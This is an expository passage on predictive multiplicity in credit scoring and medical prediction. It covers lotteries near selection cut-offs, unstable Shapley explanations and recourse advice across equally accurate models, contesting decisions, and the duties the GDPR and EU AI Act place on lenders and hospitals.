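When places are limited, averaging models can repeatedly favour the same people. Jain and colleagues studied this with partly artificial hospital records. In their main case, a programme had room for 250 of 1,000 patients, and about 320 qualified because they had at least two chronic illnesses. They sampled good models in four ways and gave the places to the patients with the highest predictions. Depending on the sampling method, between 15% and 30% of the qualified patients got no place under any model. Averaging the models also selected older patients than choosing at random among all equally successful selections would have.

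That comparison is demanding, because a hospital can tell which selections are equally successful only after it learns who was ill. But in the same study, the selection that the model ranked 10,000th contained nearly the same share of qualified patients as its first choice, so a hospital could depart slightly from the ranking and still select almost as many qualified patients. With so many possible selections, these 10,000 probably differ only in a few patients near the cut-off, so the result supports a lottery among those patients but not across the whole list.

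Jain and colleagues suggest randomising decisions near the cut-off or holding a lottery weighted by the predictions. They also describe a 2024 proposal by Jain, Creel and Wilson to use the variation among equally good models to decide where to randomise. Only people about whom the models vary a lot enter a draw. This rests on the view that people with equal claims to a scarce good deserve equal chances of getting it.

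Suppose a hospital has ten places and 20 good models. All the models put the same eight patients in the top ten, so those patients get places. For the last two places, each model chooses two of four other patients. 80% of the models choose the first of these patients, 60% the second, 40% the third and 20% the fourth. If the hospital draws one model by lot and follows it, each patient's chance of a place equals the share of models that chose them.

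If these four patients' chances of benefiting are 62%, 60%, 58% and 56%, always choosing the first two gives an expected 0.62 + 0.60 = 1.22 patients who benefit. The lottery gives

0.8 × 0.62 + 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.58 + 0.2 × 0.56 = 1.20.

The hospital gives up one successful treatment in every 50 rounds, but the third and fourth patients have a real chance. The loss is larger when a lottery covers cases that the models can distinguish. When Haghighat and colleagues drew a model at random for every case, accuracy was 1% to 4% lower than with averaging.

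A lottery suits a lender less well, because a lender can usually make one more loan without taking one away from somebody else. The lender would also have to stop rejected applicants from trying again, because an applicant whom 40% of its models would accept has a 78% chance of at least one acceptance in three independent draws.

The hospital's lottery disadvantages the patients selected by the most models. The first patient loses a place in one round out of five, sometimes to the patient picked by only 20% of the models. Jain and colleagues say that decision-makers should be ready to compensate people whose claims they fail to meet. Compensation for this patient could be a guaranteed place when the next one becomes free.

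## Giving reasons when equally accurate models give different ones

An organisation that has chosen a model still has to explain its decisions to people, usually in one of two ways. A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the prediction, such as three percentage points of risk for a low income. A counterfactual names a change that would reverse the decision, such as a higher income. Each explanation describes a single model, so the reasons may differ between models even when the decision is the same.

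### One refusal and two explanations

Suppose a lender turns down anyone whose risk of default is above 5%, and an applicant earns $42,000 a year and has a two-year credit history. Two equally accurate models put the risk at 3% for the average applicant, who earns $50,000 and has a ten-year history. Model A adds 0.4 percentage points for every $1,000 of income below the average and 0.05 points for every year of credit history below the average. Model B adds 0.05 points per $1,000 and 0.4 points per year. Both can be accurate because people with long credit histories tend to earn more, so either feature can partly stand in for the other.

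| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Points credited to low income | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Points credited to short credit history | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Change that would reverse the refusal | $4,000 more income | Four more years of history |
| Risk under the other model after that change | 6.4% | 6.4% |

With model A, the lender would tell her that her income is too low. With model B, it would tell her that her credit history is too short. Each reason is faithful to its model, but neither explains why the lender used that model. Both models refuse her, so the conflict ratio is zero and a search for disputed cases wouldn't reveal the problem.

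The points in the table are Shapley values, which the popular software SHAP estimates. To calculate them, one starts with a reference applicant (here the average one), swaps in the real applicant's features one at a time, and records how much each swap changes the prediction. Because the order can matter, one averages over all possible orders. With two features there are two orders, so for model A

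points for income = ½ × (6.2 − 3.0) + ½ × (6.6 − 3.4) = 3.2.

The first bracket adds her income before her credit history, and the second adds it afterwards.

The result depends on the reference. If the lender compared her with someone who also earns $42,000, her income would get no points under either model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes more generally that a reference isn't necessarily appropriate just because the points add up exactly to the difference in scores. It may also be unclear from the points which fact to name. If the lender groups all the facts about her credit cards together, a high total for the group could reflect a high balance or a low credit limit.

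The number of combinations doubles with each added feature, so the software usually estimates Shapley values from random samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) gives an example of a confident refusal whose reasons varied substantially between reruns of the same procedure, partly because of this sampling.

### How often the reasons differ

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often equally good models give different reasons, using three datasets on missed credit card payments, serious loan delinquency and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models of several kinds and kept the 36 that ranked people best. They also trained 100 models that differed only in random seed. They compared the Shapley values that each pair of models gave for the same 1,000 people. The table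 shows the results when the reference was a random sample of other people.

| Dataset | Models compared | Top three reasons differ | One of the top five reasons reverses direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 36 best | 79% | 55% |
| Credit cards | 100 seeds | 51% | 9% |
| Loans | 36 best | 60% | 29% |
| Loans | 100 seeds | 36% | 10% |
| Car insurance | 36 best | 77% | 24% |
| Car insurance | 100 seeds | 43% | 0.6% |

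The third column is a strict measure, since it counts two explanations as different even if they share two of their three reasons. The last column is more worrying because it counts cases in which the same fact raises a person's risk in one model and lowers it in another.

Decisions were much more stable than reasons. When each model accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed on 4% to 13% of them. In the credit card and insurance data, how much the models disagreed about a person's risk was practically unrelated to how much they disagreed about the reasons. In the loan data, the two were only weakly to moderately related. So a lender that wants to know whose reasons are unstable has to compare the explanations themselves.

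This instability allows the X-hacking described earlier, in which developers pick an accurate model for its convenient explanation. Woźnica and colleagues propose a measure of how much freedom developers have to do this. They find the feature that is among the most important in the largest share of near-best models, and subtract that share from one. If that share is 70%, the score is 0.3, and at least 30% of the models would support a different explanation.

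### Averaging the reasons

More data can bring the models' explanations closer together. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, found that the Shapley values of near-equal models varied greatly when the models were trained on fewer than 128 cases, and gradually converged as the number grew. But when two features carry almost the same information, models may still differ in which one they rely on, even with a large sample.

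In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of such features can be at once faithful to the model, stable under retraining, and complete, meaning that it always places one of two features above the other. If two features are interchangeable in the data, some good models will rely more on the first and others more on the second. A faithful ranking therefore changes with the model, and keeping the ranking fixed makes it unfaithful to some of the models unless it reports a tie.

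They recommend accepting ties:

1. Train about 25 models with different random seeds.
2. Calculate each feature's importance in each model, and average over the models.
3. Report a tie between two features if the average difference in their importance is less than about two standard errors.

With 25 models, this reduced ranking reversals to below 1%. But the theorem and the method concern a feature's importance across a whole dataset, and a rejected applicant needs reasons for her own case.

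In the loan example, averaging the Shapley values from models A and B gives income and credit history 1.8 points each. This explanation is stable, but it misdescribes the decision if the lender used only model A, in which income contributes eight times as much as credit history. If the lender instead bases the decision on the average of the two models' predictions, the explanation is both stable and faithful, because the Shapley values of an average prediction are the averages of the models' own Shapley values. This is another reason to combine models, provided the lender can tell people that two reasons mattered equally.

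### Advice that fails under another model

Unstable advice can do more harm than unstable attributions, because people may spend years following it. In *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020) tested advice on two credit datasets by generating it from one model and checking whether other models with similar accuracy would also accept an applicant who followed it. They compared two methods that look for the smallest change that would get the applicant accepted with a third that looks for changes that would make the applicant resemble real, successful ones. The third method's advice worked under other models more often in nearly all the tests, but it required more change.

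One of their examples shows why small changes can be fragile. The applicant had been 30 to 59 days late with three payments and more than 90 days late with four. One of the smallest-change methods recommended having two payments 30 to 59 days late instead of three, and two payments 60 to 89 days late instead of none. This reversed the model's prediction, but nobody would think it made the applicant a better risk. The third method recommended having no late payments at all.

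Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, looks directly for one change that a whole set of competing models would accept. The models can be of different kinds. The method works as follows:

1. Set a budget, the largest total change that the person could make, and give every model the same weight.
2. Find the change within the budget that does best by the weighted models.
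3. Increase the weight of the models that are furthest from accepting the changed applicant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually 200 times, and average the recommended changes.

In the loan example, the first round might recommend only a higher income. Model B would still refuse her, so it would get more weight, and a later round would recommend a longer credit history. The average would include some of each. Both models would approve her with about $3,600 more income and about 3.6 more years of history. That is nearly all the extra income she would need for model A alone plus nearly all the waiting she would need for model B alone, so advice that works under both requires almost twice as much change from her.

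Averaging is certain to work only when the problem has a simple enough shape, as with linear models. For decision trees, Jabbari instead keeps the single best change from any round.

Jabbari measured how hard it is to satisfy every model, using 24 linear models on a German credit dataset and limiting the change to two standard deviations. On average, a change within that limit could satisfy a single model for 92.5% of the rejected people. For 64.4%, every model could be satisfied within the limit, though not necessarily by the same change. Only 57.2% could satisfy all 24 models with one change, and the method found such a change for 57.1%. With a limit of five standard deviations, its success rate rose to 99.7%. Most people could therefore get reliable advice, but many would have to make much larger changes to follow it.

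Even this advice may fail under a model that wasn't in the set. On another credit dataset, all 24 linear models accepted every changed applicant, but not one of those applicants was acceptable to all of 50 new models. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, offer an alternative that doesn't rely on a list of models. For linear models, they approximate the whole set of competing models and calculate the lowest score that any model in it could give a changed applicant *x*:

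lowest score = *θ*ᵀ*x* − √(2ε *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*).

Here *θ* contains the best model's weights, ε is the tolerance, and *H* measures how quickly performance worsens as the weights move away from *θ*. If the lowest score is high enough for acceptance, every model in the approximated set accepts. In Jabbari's test on the dataset where the first method failed, 99% of the applicants advised by ElliCE were accepted by all 50 new models. But Jabbari's own method did at least as well with new models on four of the six datasets.

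### Who should bear the cost of reliable advice

The amount subtracted in ElliCE's formula tends to be larger for people unlike most past applicants, so the method favours advice that makes people more typical. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) argue that this is a general problem with advice designed to remain valid when the model changes. In tests on 39 datasets, more durable advice usually moved people towards profiles with mostly favourable past outcomes, which tend to reflect the majority's behaviour. It also tended to widen the differences between demographic groups in how much change the advice required.

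They propose that the lender share the burden. When it replaces its model, it can train several equally good ones and use the one that honours the most advice it has already given. If a randomly chosen new model would honour a piece of advice with probability *p*, then at least one of *k* independently chosen models would do so with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 10, this is 99.9%. That figure is for one person, but the lender has to use the same model for everybody. In tests, choosing among 10 or 100 models increased the share of advice honoured, but not always to 100%.

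A lender could avoid this problem by promising to approve anyone who makes the recommended change by a certain date, whatever model it then uses. It would have to accept some loans that its new model classifies as too risky, but the applicant could rely on the advice. Neither approach binds other lenders, so advice that works under many kinds of model is more useful to someone who expects to apply elsewhere.

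### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A lender that tells a rejected applicant what to change to get approved is treating the refusal as correct. An applicant who thinks the lender made a mistake needs evidence against the decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the usual explanations don't provide it.

They distinguish two ways a refusal can be wrong. It can be wrong about the outcome, meaning the applicant would have repaid, or about the evidence, meaning people with her recorded features default rarely enough to meet the lender's own limit. She can hardly ever prove she would repay a loan before she gets one, so most disputes will be about the evidence.

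In one of their examples, a decision tree refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 marks but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. If nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, the tree is wrong about at least one of them. But the counterfactual doesn't show which, and perhaps the tree should have refused both. (They had deliberately let this tree overfit. It was right 68% of the time on data in which accepting everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

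Similarly, an implausible attribution doesn't show that the decision was wrong. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions for slight variations of the applicant, showed that asking for a larger loan improved this person's chances. That suggests some of the model's estimates for similar applicants are wrong, but a wrong estimate can still lead to the right decision. A lender that refuses anyone whose risk is above 5% is right to refuse someone whose risk is 8%, even if its model estimates 12%.

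As mentioned earlier, Freiesleben and colleagues think that conflict among equally well-supported models can overturn a decision by the lender's own standards. They say the same of two other kinds of evidence:

- **False inputs:** the lender recorded something incorrectly, and its model would accept the applicant with the correct facts.
- **Ignored evidence:** facts that the model doesn't use would change the decision if the lender took them into account.

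The case for reversing a refusal is strongest when an input was false, because the lender can't easily defend the refusal without doubting its own model. But whether correcting the input changes the decision can still depend on the model. Suppose the applicant in the first example really earns $47,000. With the correct income, model A estimates her risk at 4.6% and model B at about 6.4%, so correcting the same mistake would get her the loan from a lender that uses A but not from one that uses B.

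On ignored evidence, Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more features makes no more wrong decisions on average than one with fewer. But the proof assumes that the lender has the extra facts about every applicant, and applicants choose which facts to submit and usually leave out unfavourable ones. A letter confirming a permanent job should count for something, but the lender has no model for estimating how much, so a person has to judge.

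### Doubt and error

The argument about conflicting models rests on a simple calculation. Suppose a share *q* of the models that a lender's development process might produce would refuse an applicant. If accepting her is the correct decision, a randomly drawn model gets it wrong with probability *q*. If refusing her is correct, the probability is 1 − *q*. Nobody knows which decision is correct, but either way

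probability of a wrong decision ≥ min(*q*, 1 − *q*).

This minimum is called the conflict ratio. For the applicant who 14 of 20 models predict will repay and 6 predict will default, the estimated ratio is 0.3.

One could object that conflict between models shows doubt about a decision, not that the decision is wrong, and this seems largely right. The bound describes the process of drawing a model, before anyone knows which one the lender will get. Once the lender has drawn one of the six models that refuse her, the refusal is either correct or incorrect, and the bound doesn't imply that it has a 30% chance of being incorrect. If she is too risky, the refusal is correct and the other 14 models are wrong.

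The bound is also the same for everyone with the same split. If the lender had drawn one of the 14 favourable models, her acceptance would be just as open to doubt, yet few people would want the lender to cancel her loan. Treating conflict as a reason to reverse only refusals requires a further principle, such as giving applicants the benefit of the doubt, which may be a good one but doesn't follow from the calculation.

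The bound also assumes that the model was drawn at random, so it may not hold if the lender chose its model on evidence relevant to cases like hers. It further assumes that people with her recorded features have a correct probability of default, which nobody can measure if she is the only one with those features.

Doubt about a decision can still lead to evidence that it was wrong. The lender can apply the counting test described earlier to past applicants on whom its models disagreed in the same way. If their default rate was clearly below 5%, refusing such people is a mistake by the lender's own standard. But a lender sees repayments only from people it accepted, so it might first have to lend to some applicants it would normally refuse.

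Conflict is therefore a good reason to review a refusal but usually not enough to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues seem right that people should at least learn about the conflict. They also recommend letting people see the facts about them used in the decision, try out other values in the model, and submit further evidence. European law may already require some of these measures. They admit that the measures could be costly and might expose trade secrets, but argue that people need such information to use a right to contest decisions.

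### What an honest notice could say

A notice should describe the model that the lender actually used. In the United States, the stated reasons must "relate only to those factors actually scored", as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes. But the notice can also say how far the decision, the reasons and the advice depend on that model. If the lender uses model A, it could write to the applicant who earns $42,000:

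> We have refused your application. Our model estimates that 6.6% of applicants with records like yours default, and our limit is 5%. The main reason in our model is your income of $42,000. A second, equally accurate model also led to a refusal, but mainly because your credit history is only two years long. We chose our model by written criteria, which we can send you. If your income reaches $46,000 within the next 12 months and your record is otherwise no worse, we will approve the same loan, even if we have changed our model by then. Other lenders may decide differently. We enclose the facts we used. If any are wrong, or you have evidence we did not consider, you can contact our review officer, who can change this decision.

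The applicant with the split vote needs a different statement: "Of 20 equally accurate models, 14 would have led us to approve your loan. A loan officer has therefore reviewed your application, and these are the officer's reasons." The lender can write this only if the officer reviewed the case and had reasons beyond the model's score.

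## What European law requires

A lender in the European Union could owe the applicant whose estimates were 4% and 6% an explanation of how its model reached 6%, a justification for using that model, or evidence of how well the model performs for people like her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, mainly gives her a right to an explanation. The AI Act, which treats AI partly as a matter of product safety, requires more information about the model and its performance. But its main rules won't apply to lending until December 2027 or to medical devices until August 2028.

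### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that an organisation makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring* describes it as a prohibition with exceptions, for example where the person consents or the decision is necessary for a contract. Under those two exceptions, the organisation must still let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human look at it.

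In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court reasoned, as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in people's protection, and that in practice a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. According to Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to the German court to decide whether an exemption in national law allowed such scoring.

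Under the judgment, an agency's choice of model can count as part of a decision about someone it never deals with. If the agency's model puts an applicant's risk at 6% and the bank refuses nearly everyone above 5%, the agency has in effect refused her. A lender probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer approve every score, either. This is an inference, because the Court was considering two separate firms, but an officer who almost always follows the score protects the applicant no better than the bank in that case did.

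### What the applicant can find out

A second case concerned how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was in fact good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). Article 15 of the GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court found that she hadn't received it, but the court that had to enforce this finding didn't know what Dun & Bradstreet should do in practice, according to the CJEU's press release.

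In its judgment of 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The same passage, quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible. Lawyers Week's *CJEU C-203/22 Dun & Bradstreet Austria* reports that she must be able to understand which of her data the company used. Sending her a complex formula isn't enough, but the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that if trade secrets prevent disclosure, an authority or court can examine the information in private.

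Suppose the applicant with estimates of 4% and 6% makes the same demand. The lender has to tell her which facts it used and how they led to 6%. It might also follow the Court's suggestion and tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the loan with smaller debts. She would like to know whether a different model using the same data would have changed the result, but the lender probably doesn't have to tell her about the model that put her risk at 4%, because it never applied that model to her.

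She could argue that the right to information exists partly so that people can contest automated decisions, and that she can't contest this one properly without knowing that an equally accurate model favoured her. That is a reasonable argument about the rule's purpose, but it is hard to reconcile with the words "actually applied", and nobody raised it before the Court in CK's case.

If a lender decides by a vote of 20 models, or sends cases to an officer when its models disagree, then all of those models are part of the procedure it applied, and it should explain their role. A lender that looks for conflicting models may therefore have more to disclose than one that doesn't. This gives lenders a reason not to look, and Articles 15 and 22 don't correct it, since neither expressly requires a lender to look for other models.

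These rules don't clearly require a justification of the model either. The closest text is a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation but isn't binding. It says that organisations should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures for profiling, and two equally accurate models would normally both meet that standard.

### The case for accuracy about individuals

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. A lender that builds its own model is both. The strictest duties concern high-risk systems, and Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that for these the Act already calls for information about individual performance. Their argument has five steps:

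1. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't define accuracy.
2. The word means more than the share of correct predictions. In its request for technical standards, the European Commission, the EU's executive, describes accuracy as the system's capability to perform its task and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy".
3. Article 11 and Annex IV require the provider to give authorities technical documentation that includes the degrees of accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 has a similar rule about the instructions that deployers receive.
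4. If equally accurate models conflict sharply over one person, models of that kind can't make a reliable prediction for that person.
5. The amount of conflict is therefore a suitable measure of performance for specific persons.

A company that sells a scoring system doesn't know who will apply to its customers for loans, so Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest that the provider give deployers a tool to calculate the conflict ratio for every applicant. They present this as one possible way to comply, and say that using the ratio to decide which cases need a person goes beyond deployers' current duties.

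### A weaker reading of the same words

The full text gives this argument less support. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to cover performance "regarding specific persons or groups of persons", and only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote the provision. Under the full wording, a provider that reports accuracy separately for men and women, or for young and old applicants, seems to comply with Article 13.

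Annex IV offers the same choice between persons and groups. It doesn't repeat "when appropriate" here, though everything on its list is required only as far as it is relevant to the system. The duty to the authorities is therefore firmer, but the applicant has no general right to see the authorities' copy of the documentation. Frohnapfel and colleagues are not quite consistent about how strong the duty is. They write in their summary that the Act requires information on performance for specific individuals, but in their detailed analysis they write that performance information "might include" it.

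The fourth and fifth steps are also open to question. Nobody can measure a model's accuracy for one person from a single loan, so the conflict ratio has to substitute for it. The ratio is a useful warning, but it isn't a degree of accuracy, because models can agree about someone and all be wrong.

The weaker reading therefore seems the safer guide to what an authority could enforce. But even on that reading, a provider can report something useful about disputed cases, because the text doesn't limit "groups" to demographic ones. Suppose a provider tests its model on 10,000 past cases and gets 9,000 right. The model is right in 620 of the 1,000 cases with a conflict ratio above 0.2, and in 8,380 of the other 9,000. The provider can report that the model is 90% accurate overall, 93% accurate where competing models mostly agree, and 62% accurate where they don't. This only requires measuring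 accuracy within groups, and a deployer could use the figures to decide which cases a person should review.

Another part of Annex IV comes closer to requiring a justification of the model. The documentation must state the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and why the performance metrics are suitable. The hospital that used written criteria to choose between models A and E could include its record of that choice here. But the Annex doesn't require providers to search for competing models. A provider that trained only one model could describe its choices truthfully without learning that other models would have reversed some of that model's decisions.

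The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions, so a deployer can at least see whether a provider chose its model by accuracy, AUC or something else.

### Human oversight and the right to an explanation

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and disregard or override its output. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat this oversight as a condition for complying with the high-risk rules. A lender therefore can't avoid those rules by having loan officers oversee its system.

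An officer who sees only the 6% estimate can't tell that the case is disputed. Frohnapfel and colleagues think a conflict tool could help, because Article 14 is meant to make a system's limits visible. Using one would be a sensible way to meet the duty, but the article doesn't prescribe it or specify which cases an officer has to examine.

Careful human review can also weaken the applicant's position under the GDPR. If the officer really makes the decision, it may no longer be solely automated, and the applicant may lose her right to learn the model's logic. The European Commission's *Article 86* helps to fill this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person makes them. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, someone who believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can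 require the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

If the officer knew that 14 of 20 models favoured the applicant and refused her anyway, the disagreement would surely belong in that explanation. If nobody compared the models, Article 86 gives her no clear way to make the lender do so. The consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), wants these explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively, which would favour a broad reading of the article. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expresses more doubt about the article's practical effect, partly because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The GDPR may already provide it for fully automated refusals, but the GDPR right is least certain when a disputed case goes to an officer.

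### Loans, medical devices and research

The AI Act identifies high-risk systems through two lists. Annex III lists uses, such as recruitment, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as toys and medical devices. The loan applicant, the woman with the ovarian tumour and the compound therefore fall under different rules.

| | Loan to a person | Model of tumour risk | Ranking of compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
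| GDPR | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply to data about molecules |
| High-risk under the AI Act | Yes, under Annex III | Yes, if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment | No |
| Explanation under Article 86 | Yes, where other EU law doesn't provide it | Usually not | No |
| High-risk rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | – |

The Annex III entry for lending covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, so a model that scores only companies falls outside it. Some systems on the Annex III list are exempt from the high-risk rules because they pose no significant risk, but a lender can't use this exemption for credit scoring because it profiles people.

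A model that estimates a patient's risk of cancer is normally high-risk only if it counts as a medical device and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so the woman with the tumour does not have it. A patient competing for one of ten places on a treatment programme might have it, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential healthcare services. Annex III also includes emergency triage systems.

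The Act's high-risk rules don't cover compound selection. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, and it excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system before that system reaches the market, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Even if a drug company's software fell outside these exemptions, Annex III doesn't list ranking molecules as a high-risk use. No rule discussed here requires the company to explain why it tested one compound and not another. A model that chose patients for a clinical trial would be different, because it would use personal data and might be a medical device.

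### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them days before that date, citing delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. Medical devices stayed within the high-risk rules, and only machinery moved to a separate regime, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. But the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular requirements where product law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical models could still change.

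The Omnibus didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, but the article has no practical effect yet because no system counts as high-risk until the rules on classification apply. The Commission explained this in slides on its original proposal, which are in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The final dates, listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, have the same consequence. If a lender refuses an applicant in December 2026, she can therefore use her rights under the GDPR, but not Article 86 or the AI Act's rules on accuracy.

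A lender that lawfully puts a scoring system into service before 2 December 2027 can generally keep using it without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements until the lender makes a significant change to the design. Replacing the model with an equally accurate one might count as such a change. If it does, a lender might hesitate to adopt a model that is more stable, or fairer to a small group, because the switch would bring the whole system under the Act.

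The technical standards are meant to turn phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" into tests that a provider can run. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them, and they were originally due in 2025. In July 2026, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) still described them as forthcoming. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Standards are voluntary, however, and the new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes.

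Frohnapfel and colleagues say it is unclear how far the standards will cover individual performance. If they require only overall accuracy and accuracy by group, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity without ever looking for competing models. A 2022 international specification covers how to measure the performance of classification models, and a newer version is due to replace it as part of the standards work.

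### What to keep on file

Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider has to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation includes the design choices and the reasons for them, the metrics, the accuracy overall and for the relevant persons or groups, and the oversight measures. The provider also has to write instructions for deployers. To defend disputed cases, it should also document the tolerance it used, the competing models it found, its rule for choosing among them, and the chosen model's accuracy on the cases where they disagree, although the Act doesn't clearly require these.

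A deployer has to follow the instructions for use, make sure the input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and assign oversight to competent people. It should be able to show that it has done all of this. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*). To give explanations under the GDPR or Article 86, it needs a record of each decision showing the facts used, the model version, the output, and what any officer did with that output. If the deployer checked other models, the record should include their outputs and the reason for the final decision.

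The AI Act requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for a disputed case. An applicant who asks about a refusal after nine months can't get a proper answer if the lender has replaced its model and deleted the log. Since the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary, the lender should set a retention period in advance, such as the time an applicant has to bring a claim.

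## Deciding on a treatment

When two equally good models lead to different treatments for a patient, the hospital needs to know how much depends on the choice between them. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile above a 10% risk of disease. This means that treating someone who has the disease does nine times as much good as treating someone who doesn't does harm. If that harm counts as 1, then for a patient with risk *p*

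expected gain from treating = 9*p* − (1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 1.

For the woman with estimates of 7% and 13%, the gain from treatment is −0.3 by the first estimate and +0.3 by the second. If the hospital follows the worse estimate, she loses 0.3 on average, which is less than a third of the harm of one unnecessary treatment. For a patient with estimates of 9.3% and 40%, the gains are −0.07 and +3. This patient loses 0.07 from being treated if the lower estimate is the better one, and loses 3 from not being treated if the higher one is. The hospital should therefore treat unless it thinks the higher estimate has less than about a 2% chance of being the better one.

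Gaps this wide do occur. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, changing only the measure that developers used to tune the model's settings moved one patient's estimated risk of colorectal cancer from 1.5% to 51%.

The loss of 0.3 is small only as an average for one person. If the woman does have cancer, not treating her does as much harm as nine unnecessary treatments. A hospital that follows the worse estimate for 1,000 women like her does as much as 300.

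### Equal AUCs and different decisions

In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026) built five models to diagnose deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. All five used the same six facts about 6,087 patients with symptoms of a clot, 19% of whom had one. Ordinary logistic regression, ridge regression (a version that keeps the weights small) and a neural network each had an AUC of 0.84, while a random forest had 0.81 and a support vector machine had 0.82.

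The decision threshold was 2%, because a missed clot can be fatal. Patient 195 had an estimated risk of 2.8% by ridge regression, 1.2% by the neural network and 1.1% by logistic regression. These three models had the same AUC, so the choice among them determined whether the patient was above the threshold. The two weaker models gave 0% and 10%. For patient 1142, the estimates ranged from 3% to 37%, all above the threshold.

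The three tied models would also have led to very different numbers of ultrasound scans if every patient at or above 2% had one. The last column is calculated from the published error rates.

| Model | AUC | Clots missed | Patients without a clot correctly ruled out | Patients scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 2% | 31% | about 74% |
| Ridge regression | 0.84 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
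| Neural network | 0.84 | 18% | 75% | about 36% |

Using a 2% threshold means treating one missed clot as being as bad as 49 unnecessary scans. Compared with logistic regression, the neural network avoids about 2,170 unnecessary scans, but this is too few to make up for the roughly 183 additional clots it misses. Ridge regression finds about 23 more clots than logistic regression but leads to about 1,530 more unnecessary scans, which is slightly too many. So although the three models rank patients equally well, a hospital that counted these consequences would have a reason to choose logistic regression.

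Part of the difference comes from calibration. The neural network looked well calibrated over the whole range of risks, but about 5% of the patients whose risk it estimated at below 2% had a clot. Yusufujiang and colleagues tested the models on the same patients they had used to build them, so all of these figures may be too favourable.

*Predictive divergence in machine learning models for clinical mortality risk* (Magalhães and Chiavegatto Filho, 2026) used data on 4,377 patients from five Brazilian hospitals to compare five models that predict whether a patient with Covid-19 will die in hospital. The models' AUCs were almost identical, at 0.85 to 0.86, but their estimates for the same patients matched only loosely. The R² between pairs of models, which is the share of the variation in one model's estimates that the other's explain, ranged from 0.56 to 0.80.

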